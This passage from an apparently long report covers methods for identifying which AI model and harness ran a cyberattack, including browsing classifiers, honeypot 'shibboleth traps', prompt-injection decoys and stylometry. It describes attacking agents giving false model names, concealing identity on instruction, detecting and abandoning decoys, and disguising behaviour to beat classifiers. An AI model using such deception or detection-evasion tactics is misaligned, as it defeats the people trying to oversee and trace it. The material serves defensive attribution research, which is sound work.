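Much of the evidence in Kang and colleagues' study comes from parts of the system that the model doesn't control. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and this list varies with the software. Each request for a page also carries headers, short lines that describe the browser and the request. AutoGen's headers gave conflicting information about its browser, while Browser Use sent combinations of headers that break the rules browsers follow. Changing the model inside either framework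 would probably not affect these signs.

Disguise doesn't reliably remove identifying traces. Stealth tools for web agents often make the agents easier to detect, because a false browser name may not match the way the software opens its connections.

An agent's behaviour on a page can also come from its framework. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appears only when the mouse pointer is over a panel. An agent that works from screenshots has to move the pointer there to see the button, but one that reads the page's code may find it without doing so. A log of mouse movements could therefore distinguish two agents that run the same model. Behaviour also helped distinguish the Claude and Gemini agents, which had almost identical network traces but moved the mouse and pressed keys differently.

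The 100% figure comes from a controlled experiment on a purpose-built website, where every agent received the same instructions. Still, recognising an agent's harness could help identify the model, because an investigator could then apply a classifier trained on that harness. This requires reference sessions for each combination of model and harness, so 14 models and ten harnesses would need 140 sets, before allowing for different tasks. The classifier in *Known By Their Actions* takes about three seconds to train, but collecting the sessions took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercially hosted models. If an attacker has written a private harness, investigators can't collect reference sessions for it unless they obtain a copy.

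### Delays and changed instructions

An attacker who knows about these methods can try to disrupt them by adding random pauses between an agent's actions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this, the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions fell sharply as the pauses grew. The classifier recovered most of its accuracy when they retrained it on sessions with similar pauses. It then relied more on features such as where the agent clicked and how often the agent pressed keys like Enter and the arrows.

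They also gave every model the same browsing procedure, which included starting with one short search, checking results in the order shown and stopping after choosing the best product. With four models, this cut the classifier's average F1 from 92% to 44%. After retraining on sessions that followed the procedure, the classifier scored 96%, so the instructions had changed how the models browsed but left them distinguishable.

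Both recoveries depended on labelled examples of the disguised behaviour. A website that sees the same agents every day might be able to produce such examples, but the victim of a single intrusion would have to guess how the attacker had disguised the model's behaviour and reproduce that disguise with every candidate model.

Instructions can alter an agent's behaviour even when nobody means to hide anything. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) had AI agents imitate known hacking groups. The harness gave every attacking agent the same base instructions, about 2,500 tokens long, which set out the phases of an attack, from reconnaissance to cleaning up, and ranked methods from quick and stealthy to noisy. A second set of instructions described the habits of the group to imitate. A classifier trained on the order of commands in such sessions would partly learn patterns that came from the instructions. It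 might then fail to distinguish two models that followed the same instructions, or mistake one model imitating two groups for two attackers.

### Short logs and unlisted models

Identification also improves as more events are recorded. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, the average F1 was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for complete sessions. A shell command may provide more information than a click, so fewer entries might be enough in an intrusion log.

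A long log is not always enough, though, because these methods assume that each session comes from a single agent. The Hugging Face log contained thousands of actions, but about 700 agents took part in the attack, using more than one model and sharing tools. An investigator would have to separate the agents' actions before looking for any one model's habits, and could attribute some actions to the wrong agent.

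The prototype that did most of the damage in that attack would also have been missing from any outsider's list of candidates. To test how well their classifier detects unlisted models, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out each of the 14 models in turn. They measured how often the classifier rated a session from the missing model as less familiar than a session from a listed one, where 50% is chance. The rate was above 60% for most models, and the highest was 84%, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

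Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was on the list, but when it was left off, it scored between 38% and 47% on three of the four sets of tasks. Its sessions tended to look more familiar than those of models the classifier had learned. Investigators can therefore mistake a model with very distinctive habits for another one if they have no recorded sessions of it.

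## Decoy services that draw out a model's identity

An ordinary attack log records the agent's actions, but much of what an agent does depends on its task and harness as well as its model. A defender who runs a honeypot can get better evidence by making the agent do things that help identify its model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that appear to hold valuable passwords and keys. To obtain them, an agent has to name its model, write several short documents or wait for a slow reply. These steps resemble normal procedures on a company's servers, so the agent has a reason to comply.

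The researchers call the services shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which people's pronunciation of one word revealed who they were. When 15 models attacked the traps in simulations, the two traps that collected model names and writing led to the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks. Most of that accuracy came from agents correctly naming their own models, which an attacker can prevent.

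### Earlier decoys that relied on prompt injection

The first honeypots for AI agents used prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in the hope that the model will obey it. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) added such text to a decoy server's login message, command outputs and files. The text was an instruction to run a command that no ordinary attack program would run. A person could still follow the instruction, so the researchers also measured how quickly the visitor replied. Their own GPT-4o test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too little time for a person to read the text and type an answer.

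In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. One often took more than ten seconds between commands and may well have been a person who had followed the instructions in the text. The method could detect an agent but could not identify which model it ran.

Other researchers used decoys to stop agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that injects text to keep an attacking agent busy with pointless work, or to make it open a connection through which the defender can take over the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded in over 95% of tests against models of that time. Taking over the machine could give a defender the settings and session logs that name the model, but this is hacking back, which few defenders can use. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies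 less on injected instructions. Most of its 15 techniques exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as biases and limited memory, to detect or disrupt agents.

Models have since become better at recognising injected instructions. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues tested whether such instructions could still get a model to reveal its name. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, attacked several versions of the same decoy server. When agents had to name their model to open a connection, they gave the true name in 14 of 15 attacks. When injected text told them to report the name, they gave the true one in none of 30 attacks, but often sent an empty message or a made-up name.

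The injected text also exposed the decoy. Every agent that encountered it recognised it as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 attacks usable for this comparison, the agent then called the server a honeypot or trap. No agent treated the required name field as hostile during an attack. The researchers tested only one published style of injection, and they expect a more effective one would look much like an ordinary requirement of the service.

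### How much a step reveals

Pasquini and colleagues describe a decoy as a series of gates, where a gate is any action a visitor can take, such as logging in, opening a page or filling in a form. The defender sees the visitor's inputs at each gate, and some gates reveal much more than others.

They define a gate's discriminative power, δ, as the average difference between what two configurations enter at it, where a configuration is a model together with its harness:

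δ(g) = E<sub>c≠c′</sub> [ TV( g(A<sub>c</sub>), g(A<sub>c′</sub>) ) ]

Here g(A<sub>c</sub>) is the probability distribution of the inputs that an agent with configuration c supplies to gate g, and E is the average over all pairs of different configurations. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two configurations assign to each possible input. It is 0 if both configurations behave identically at the gate and 1 if they never supply the same input.

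Suppose a gate requires a reason for requesting a key, and two models running in the same harness choose among three reasons:

| Reason given | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine maintenance | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Key replacement | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 1.00, so the total variation distance is 0.50. There is only one pair of configurations, so δ is also 0.50. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to answer "A" for routine maintenance and "B" for the other two reasons. That rule is right for 70% of A's answers and 80% of B's, or 75% overall. In general, the best possible accuracy for two equally likely models after one answer is (1 + TV)/2, so with a δ of 0 the defender would be right only 50% of the time, the same as chance.

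The average distance δ can be high even when the gate barely separates two of the models. If a third model always gave a reason that A and B never use, its distance from each would be 1. The average would then rise to (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, but the defender would still confuse A and B as often as before.

Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a gate that accepts free text, because there are too many possible inputs. The researchers therefore improved their traps by trial and error. Claude Opus 5 designed a trap, agents attacked it, and another AI agent tried to sort the resulting logs by model without seeing the labels. The attacking agents were then asked whether they had suspected a honeypot, and a separate agent revised the trap. The attacking models came from the same list of 15 used in the final tests, so the traps may separate those models better than they would separate newer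 ones.

### Names that agents give

One trap imitates a server that uses MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and appears to hold access keys for a set of substations. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server request text from the visitor's model. The trap makes this feature compulsory and requires the visitor to name the model that will write the text. Pasquini and colleagues call such a step a declarative gate. The error message describes the name's required format but gives no example, because agents would copy it.

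Agents often give false names without being told to. Across the three traps that require a name, agents gave at least one false name in 32% of attacks. Most of the borrowed names belonged to retired models. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of one particular old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, and 12 gave GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that these names are common in training data or that distillation passed them on. In one attack, an agent running Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names and spellings, and gave its exact name only once.

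To deal with this, the researchers compiled a list of common false names, including retired models, placeholders and company names without a model. They take the first properly formed model name that is not on the list. In one attack, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 first gave six names of older Claude, GPT and Gemini models, all of which the trap refused. The rule picks the seventh name it gave, Claude Sonnet 5, and ignores the eighth, which was another old Claude model.

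The rule was right in 89% of attacks, compared with 76% for accepting the first name the agent gave. It found the true name in all but one of the attacks in which the agent ever gave that name.

Unlike a comparison with stored samples, a declared name can identify a model that the defender has never seen. But the rule would reject a true name if the attacker was running an old model on the list. It would also give the wrong answer if a reseller had substituted another model and the agent repeated the advertised name.

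### Comparing what agents write

Once an agent has given an acceptable name, the MCP trap requires a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Another trap poses as a company's change-approval desk and uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. It requires a plan, a notice to the control room, a backup plan and a message to an engineer. These required steps are behavioural gates, and the way the agent completes them is the evidence.

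In May 2026, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown that fingerprinting a model from its text would work inside a honeypot. They warned that the agent's text might be short, mixed with commands or altered by the harness. Requiring the agent to submit documents largely avoids the first two problems. The MCP trap rejects entries that are under 80 characters or repeat an earlier one, and it receives the documents in separate fields from commands.

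Pasquini and colleagues compare the writing with samples from known models in four steps:

1. They split each text into character n-grams, which are runs of two to five characters within a word. The word "verify" contains "ve", "ver", "veri" and so on.
2. They count the n-grams and give more weight to those that are unusual across the whole collection of texts. Each text becomes a long list of numbers.
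3. They average the lists from one attack to get that attack's fingerprint, f. The average fingerprint of a known model's recorded attacks serves as its template, T<sub>m</sub>.
4. They subtract the overall average, μ, from the fingerprint and from every template, and choose the model whose template has the highest cosine similarity to the fingerprint.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, or lists of numbers, point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. It is the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the two magnitudes, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

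Suppose there are only two n-grams and two models. With the average subtracted, model A's template is (3, −4), meaning that A uses the first n-gram more than average and the second less. Model B's template is (−3, 4). If the new attack's fingerprint is (4, −3), its similarity to A is (4×3 + 3×4)/(5×5), or 0.96. Its similarity to B is −0.96, so the method attributes the attack to A.

The more complex methods the researchers tried did no better than this simple one on known models and did worse on new ones. A defender can add a model by recording a few of its attacks, without retraining anything.

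The comparison always returns the nearest template and never "unknown", although the researchers call it "open-set" because it is easy to add models to it. In all their tests, the true model was among the templates.

### How often the traps were right

The main tests used 15 models in three general-purpose harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 was the only model run in a fourth harness, Claude Code. The researchers ran six attacks for each pairing of model and harness. Each attack had one of seven tasks, such as finding weaknesses, collecting passwords or getting in unnoticed, and each task could be worded in five ways.

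The combined method uses the declared name if the rule accepts one, and the writing comparison otherwise. The researchers tested it on familiar tasks and harnesses, then on a task missing from the recorded samples, and then on a missing harness:

| Trap and evidence | Familiar | New task | New harness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MCP, declared name | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP, writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
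| MCP, combined | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A, declared name | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A, writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A, combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

A third trap was a decoy server reached through SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. It collected only names, which were correct 84% of the time.

Comparing an agent's writing with the models' templates adds only two or three percentage points of accuracy over declared names alone, because the combined method uses the comparison only when the agent has not given an acceptable name. If the attacker had prevented every agent from naming itself, a defender would have had to rely on the writing. The comparison is far better than guessing, which would be right 7% of the time, but on familiar tasks it was wrong in about half of attacks. It can still narrow the search, since the true model was among the three closest templates 67% of the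 time on the MCP trap and 78% on the A2A trap.

Identification from writing lost no more than four points in new harnesses, whereas the performance of the browsing classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues tested fell almost to chance. One likely reason is that a trap requires the same documents whatever the agent's task and harness, so the defender always compares documents of the same kind.

Accuracy in identifying models from their writing ranged from 81% for Grok-4.6 to 21% for GLM-5.3. It was 38% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 35% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is a practical weakness because attackers have used DeepSeek's models in real intrusions.

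### Identifying the harness

A harness affects an agent's writing less than the model does, so Pasquini and colleagues built a separate trap that tests how the harness handles the agent's commands. The trap looks like a system that updates a fleet of remote computers. Its log contains three fake credentials, and any one of them lets the agent continue.

Some harnesses hide passwords and keys in the output of a command before the model sees it. The model then has only a shortened version, and if it tries to log in with that version, the trap can recognise how the harness shortened it. The three credentials have different formats, and the four harnesses treat them differently:

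| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | whole | shortened | whole | whole |
| Two-part token | shortened | whole | whole | whole |
| Three-part token | shortened | shortened | whole | whole |

If the harness is one of these four, an agent that logs in with the complete three-part token must therefore be using OpenCode or Claude Code. An agent that logs in with the complete two-part token could be using OpenCode, Claude Code or OpenClaw.

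The trap next tests time limits by taking 150 seconds to answer a request that would normally finish at once. Some harnesses stop a slow command after a fixed time. Others leave it running but let the model continue, so new requests arrive while the old one is still waiting. A harness with a longer limit waits for the answer. The researchers knew which behaviour to expect from each of about twenty harnesses because they had read the default settings in the source code.

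The last test detects parallel calls. The trap's instructions require the agent to check several computers, and each check takes a second or two. A model often requests all the checks in a single step. If the harness runs them at the same time, the requests overlap in the trap's log; otherwise, each request arrives only after the trap has answered the previous one.

The method keeps only the harnesses that fit every observation. Some observations are decisive, but others only favour one harness, because the model could have caused the same pattern. For instance, a model may set its own time limit, or request the checks one at a time even though the harness could run them together.

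The method named the right harness in 92% of attacks, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four harnesses. Decisive observations identified the harness in 44% of attacks, always correctly. Weaker evidence gave the right answer in another 47% of attacks, but it also gave some wrong answers. The researchers wrote the rules before running the attacks, which makes the result more convincing. However, Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that harness from those of its model.

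An attacker could change a harness's default settings, and a new version might change them too. A privately written harness would match known defaults only by coincidence. Still, an investigator who recognised a common harness would know which reference sessions to use with a classifier of commands or browsing.

### When agents hide their names

Pasquini and colleagues also told agents to conceal which model they ran and name another real model instead. The test used the A2A trap, six models and one task, which was to gain initial access. The agents gave the false name in 92% of attacks, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method's accuracy also fell to 8%, because it uses the declared name whenever that name is acceptable.

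Accuracy from writing fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. The instructions covered the agents' identity but not their style, so the agents kept their usual wording. The researchers therefore suggest accepting a declared name only if the defender has a writing template for that model, and otherwise comparing the writing. With this change, the combined method was right in 79% of the attacks with false names. However, the defender would reject a true name if the model had no template, and would still be misled by a false name if that model had one.

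The 81% and 77% accuracies are much higher than the 54% in the main test on the same trap, but this isn't evidence that writing works better when agents lie, because accuracy was 81% even for agents not told to lie. The choice of six models explains only a little of the difference. In the main tests, average accuracy from writing was about 53% for those six, compared with about 49% for all 15.

The concealment test's narrower conditions probably matter more. Every attack had the same task, and five of the six models ran in Hermes Agent. The stored templates came from all the main attacks, which included every model, harness and task in the concealment test. In the main tests, the researchers had to hold back some attacks to test the templates on. They also counted an attack as a failure if the agent wrote no text, which may have happened less often with a single task.

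The test is good evidence that hiding a model's name does not by itself disguise its writing. It is weaker evidence that accuracy would reach 77% in other attacks. The 36% and 54% from the main tests are more cautious estimates for a concealed agent with an unfamiliar task, although the agents in those tests were not trying to hide. The researchers did not test agents that also disguised their writing.

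### Models and attackers missing from the tests

Most of the 15 models would carry out the attacks without refusing. The strongest closed models often refuse such tasks, so the researchers could include few of them. They tested Claude Opus 5 through a programme that gives approved users access for security work. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the traps would identify the best closed models if attackers got past their refusals or stole their weights.

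The list also appears to contain no models that third parties had fine-tuned. A model fine-tuned not to refuse requests might still give the original model's name, or it might have learned a different one, and the fine-tuning could also change its writing.

### Agents that recognise a decoy

A decoy is of no use if the agent recognises it and leaves. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) compared agents that differed only in whether their instructions explained the known signs of honeypots. Agents without the explanation identified 19% of the decoys, while those with it identified 97% and mistook a real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups came across the signs about equally often, but the uninformed agents did not interpret them as evidence of a decoy.

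These tests used widely available open-source honeypots, whose weaknesses researchers have studied for years. A newly designed trap should be harder to recognise, but attackers can study the code that Pasquini and colleagues have published. Pasquini's team proposes to keep generating new traps, so defenders would also have to keep recording new samples of each model's responses.

Attackers can also design agents to check whether a target is a decoy. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that estimate whether a machine is genuine before and after breaking in, and abandon it if it looks like a decoy. Such an agent might give a name but leave before writing the documents.

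However, an agent that recognises a decoy does not always leave. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a study by the security company Horizon3.ai in which 21 models marked what looked worth attacking in lists of files and logs. The models chose the bait about 78% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Even when a model's reasoning had flagged something as suspicious, the model still chose it in about 73% of cases. These models answered a single question without tools or memory, so working agents may behave differently. hrbrmstr also mentions an experiment by the company Tracebit in which telling an AI attacker that decoys might be present sharply reduced its success.

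These studies suggest that decoys work best against attackers who have not prepared their agents for them. An agent that suspects a trap but carries on still leaves evidence, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that it could plant misleading evidence.

### Few real agents so far

Honeypots have recorded very few confirmed AI attackers. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the public dashboard for Reworr and Volkov's project, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential AI agents and three confirmed ones. An agent counted as confirmed only if it followed the injected text and replied quickly. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the total had passed 21 million interactions by early 2026, but the numbers of potential and confirmed agents had not changed.

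AI attackers may have been rare on the open internet at that time or may have chosen other targets. Some may also have recognised the injected text and ignored it, as newer models tend to do, so these counts could miss agents that a shibboleth trap would have caught.

Pasquini and colleagues have put a few of their traps online and recorded real attacks, but too few to measure accuracy. In one attack, the agent's declared name was DeepSeek-V4.1 and its harness was DeepSeek Harness, neither of which the researchers had tested. A declared name can therefore point to a model that no template covers. But no one has published the attacker's files or a provider's records for that attack, so the name can't be confirmed.

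## Identifying a model from the style of its text and code

Investigators can use a decoy to make an agent write something, but they often already have text it wrote, such as phishing messages, a ransom note or a script's source code. Stylometry, which identifies an author from measurable writing habits, needs only that text, even if it was saved months ago.

A classifier can identify the model behind a single text more than 95% of the time if it was trained on the same kind of text from the same models. Accuracy drops to between 65% and 75% when both the model version and the kind of text are new to the classifier, and it can fall much further if another model rewrites the text. Classifiers also tend to attribute text from some of the newest open-weight models to Claude or GPT, which is a problem because attackers can run those open-weight models privately.

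### Why models write differently

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software running it uses those probabilities to pick one. Two models may answer questions equally well, but one may open with "Certainly" much more often. One such preference is weak evidence of which model wrote a text, but a page of text reflects hundreds of them.

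Some preferences come from the text a model first learned from, although developers use much of the same web data. Developers then train the model on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which shapes its tone, length and layout. In two experiments in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), style came mostly from this later training. The researchers took Llama and Gemma models without this later training and trained both on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

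Developers also divide text into tokens in different ways, so a rare surname may be one token in one model and four in another. This probably leaves some trace in the writing, but the trace is hard to separate from the effects of training.

The settings used to pick tokens have very little detectable effect on the text. When Sun and colleagues ran the same Llama model with four common methods of picking tokens, a classifier could tell the output of any two methods apart at most 60% of the time. So an attacker who changes only how randomly the model picks tokens probably does little to disguise it.

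### How a classifier reaches a verdict

For their main test, Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

A simpler classifier shows how word choice becomes a verdict. It counts and weights single words and pairs of neighbouring words, much as Pasquini and colleagues did with runs of characters. It then calculates a score for each model m:

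s<sub>m</sub> = b<sub>m</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>m,i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> measures how prominent phrase i is in the text, w<sub>m,i</sub> is a number learned in training that is high if model m favours the phrase, and b<sub>m</sub> is a starting value. The formula p<sub>m</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>m</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup> converts the scores s<sub>m</sub> into probabilities, where the sum runs over all the candidates.

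Suppose there are only two candidates and two phrases, and both starting values are 0. "Certainly" adds 2 to ChatGPT's score and subtracts 1 from Claude's, while "according to the text" adds 2 to Claude's score and subtracts 1 from ChatGPT's. A text with only "certainly" gives ChatGPT a score of 2 and Claude a score of −1, which makes the probability of ChatGPT about 95%. A text with both phrases gives each model a score of 1, so the classifier rates them equally likely.

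With thousands of phrases, this method was right 85.5% of the time on the five models. The 97.1% came from a larger neural network, which can also use the context of each word. By removing one kind of information at a time and retraining the network, Sun and colleagues measured how much each kind contributed:

| What the classifier could see | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Complete responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
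| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout only, such as headings, lists and bold type | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the information that identified a model was in its word choice, including its use of very common words. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four models. Formatting also helped, but a plain-text ransom note has none. When the researchers told four smaller open-weight models to avoid formatting, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and a limit of 100 words reduced it to 93.0%.

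The five models came from five companies, so the classifier didn't have to distinguish between versions of the same model. When it had to distinguish between four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was right only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Style evidently identifies the vendor much more reliably than the exact model.

### Short texts and new versions

Even a phishing message of only a hundred words may be long enough to help identify the model. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and was already about 50% with the first token alone. Most other tests also use short texts. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark of book-length texts, lists six earlier collections, and in five of them the texts average about 500 words or less.

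New model versions make identification harder. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine existing methods, including the one from Sun and colleagues, could name the model family (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama) behind texts of 90 to 220 words. They trained each method on news, encyclopedia articles, academic prose and product reviews written by the oldest of four versions in each family. They then tested it on text from the three later versions, on patents and answers to technical questions, and on both changes together.

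They also built their own method, ATLAS, which adapts a separate copy of one language model to predict each family's writing. To classify a new text, ATLAS compares the probabilities that the copies give to each token and limits how much any one token can affect the result.

ATLAS scores text in a way that prevents one odd name or technical term from deciding the result. For example, with two families and a text of four tokens, copy A might give the first three tokens a probability of 0.2 each and the last one 0.001, while copy B gives all four 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities gives B a product more than 12 times A's, entirely because of the last token. ATLAS instead gives a copy a score of 1 for each token it predicts at least as well as its rival. For any other token, the score is the copy's probability divided by the rival's. A scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, an average of about 0.75. B scores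 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, an average of about 0.63, so ATLAS chooses A.

| What had changed since training | Sun and colleagues' method | ATLAS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Kind of text | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Model version | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Random guessing among five families would be right 20% of the time, so even 65% accuracy is useful as a lead. But these methods only had to name a family, and at least a quarter of their answers were still wrong when both things changed. Attackers' messages also differ more from the training samples than patents do, because few researchers collect text such as ransom notes from every model.

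Defenders can reduce the problem by recording samples from new versions as they appear, and they don't need many. Ko and colleagues report that ATLAS still identified the family of a new version 80% of the time with 1,000 texts per family instead of 30,000.

### Whether a machine wrote it, and which machine

Current systems are much better at telling that a machine wrote a text than at telling which machine did. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave leading models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written.

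The false positive rate may be higher on new material. Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had judged human, although a machine may have written some of them. Mixed authorship is also harder to detect. The best detector caught 81% of texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the words, as a fraudster with poor English might arrange. Some of those texts had only light edits.

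Desai and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify which model wrote a text, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The best detector, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 60% of texts, the right model family for 41% and the exact model for 11%. It named the right developer for 99.8% of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for only 35% of texts by the other eight developers' models.

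The detector usually named an older model from the right company. It gave the exact version 64% of the time for three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from the 24 models released in 2026. A detector of this kind can name only versions it has learned about, and an attacker in late 2026 would probably be using a version it hasn't.

The detectors also had to explain their answers, and the three best gave largely the same reasons. They associated GPT with hedged claims and curly quotation marks, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and stock clichés. An investigator can check such reasons against the text, but some are unreliable because email programs and web forms often change quotation marks and dashes automatically.

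### Open-weight models that look like closed ones

Most of the mistakes on other developers' models followed a pattern. Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max to GPT. Distillation may explain some of this, since a model trained on Claude's answers can pick up Claude's style.

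The detectors may also name a familiar model when they don't recognise the real one. In most of the texts from open-weight models that they attributed to Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which fits this explanation. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose texts did show those traits according to the detectors.

Classifiers that must choose from a fixed list of models make similar errors. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list, their classifier labelled 83% of Grok's responses as ChatGPT. When ATLAS covered only GPT, Claude and Gemini, it matched 85% of texts by Kimi K2.6 with Claude. Kimi K2.6 does have a recognisable style, because Fable 5.2, which had no list, correctly named its developer, Moonshot, for 77% of its texts. Ko and colleagues rightly present their figure only as a resemblance.

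ATLAS can also reject a text if none of its adapted copies predicts the text better than the original language model does. This check rejected 68% of texts by Falcon3 and 75% by Granite 3.0, both older models, but at most 0.4% of texts by each of seven recent models from DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. It would therefore almost never reject text from the unlisted models an attacker is most likely to use.

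Even if an investigator concludes from its style that Claude wrote a phishing message, the attacker may have run an open-weight model on private hardware.

### Source code

A model has fewer choices when writing code than when writing prose, because a program has to work and the task determines much of its content. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) therefore compares programs that different models wrote for the same task. It attributes what the programs share to the task and looks for each model's style in the rest.

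The differences between models can be easy to see. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for a C program that prints one line. The two programs were identical except that GPT-4o had added two comments, which are notes in the code that the computer ignores.

The full study used 32,000 C programs, 4,000 from each of eight models. Its best classifier distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 with 97.6% accuracy, and identified the correct model among five from different companies with 95.4% accuracy. It used only the first 512 tokens of each program, perhaps a few dozen lines, and other classifiers improved little when given more. DeepSeek-V3 was the hardest of the five to identify; the classifier correctly labelled 723 of its 800 programs.

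Comments were the strongest clue. When the researchers removed comments, one standard classifier's accuracy on the five models fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. This would matter in many malware investigations, because compiling a C program into an executable removes its comments. Bisztray and colleagues note that some of a human programmer's style survives compilation, though identification becomes less accurate. Their tests covered only source code, which investigators are more likely to have when the malware is a script.

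The programs also came from only 300 task templates, such as sorting a list of a given length, so many test programs may have closely resembled ones the classifier had already seen. The classifier still recognised GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on entirely new tasks, but the researchers did not report a similar check for the other models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) also found that its classifier worked well on 500 fresh samples from new tasks. Both studies assume that the true model is one of the candidates.

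Bisztray and colleagues also did not test deliberately disguised code. They cite earlier research on human programmers in which edits designed to mislead two leading classifiers succeeded in 99% of attempts.

Asking a chatbot whether it wrote a piece of code is less reliable than using a trained classifier. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to judge whether single programs were their own. The models' balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where 50% is chance. When models had to pick their own program from a pair, their success depended largely on whether it was the longer one. When the researchers removed comments and standardised variable names, ten of the twelve results they retested fell to chance. A trained classifier could still tell most of the pairs apart, so the code contained evidence that the models had not used.

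### Malware that looked machine-written

Security companies have judged malicious code to be machine-written mainly from its comments and structure. In April 2024, Proofpoint described an attack on German organisations that used a script with a grammatically correct and very specific comment above each part. Proofpoint concluded that the attackers had used a language model to write or rewrite the script, or had copied it from somebody who had. Later that year, HP's security researchers reached a similar conclusion about scripts aimed at French speakers, citing their structure, the comments explaining each line, and the French names of functions and variables.

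Neither company named a model. Many models and some people write careful comments, so these comments are moderate evidence that a model wrote the code, but very weak evidence of which model. When Unit 42 did name DeepSeek in its July 2026 case, it relied on the attacker's exposed files.

The model that wrote the code may not be the one that carried out the attack, since agents can use one another's tools, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. A phishing message composed during the attack is better evidence, because the attacking agent is more likely to have written it.

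### What rewriting does to the evidence

When one model rewrites another's text, the result has stylistic traits of both. Most of the words come from the rewriter, while the selection, order and emphasis of the facts still reflect the original model. A classifier that relies on word choice may therefore attribute the text to the rewriter, or to a third model whose style resembles the mixture.

Two studies measured the loss and got very different results. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the responses of their five models. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) tested passages from seven models:

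| Change to the text | Sun and colleagues | *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 97.8% | 98.7% |
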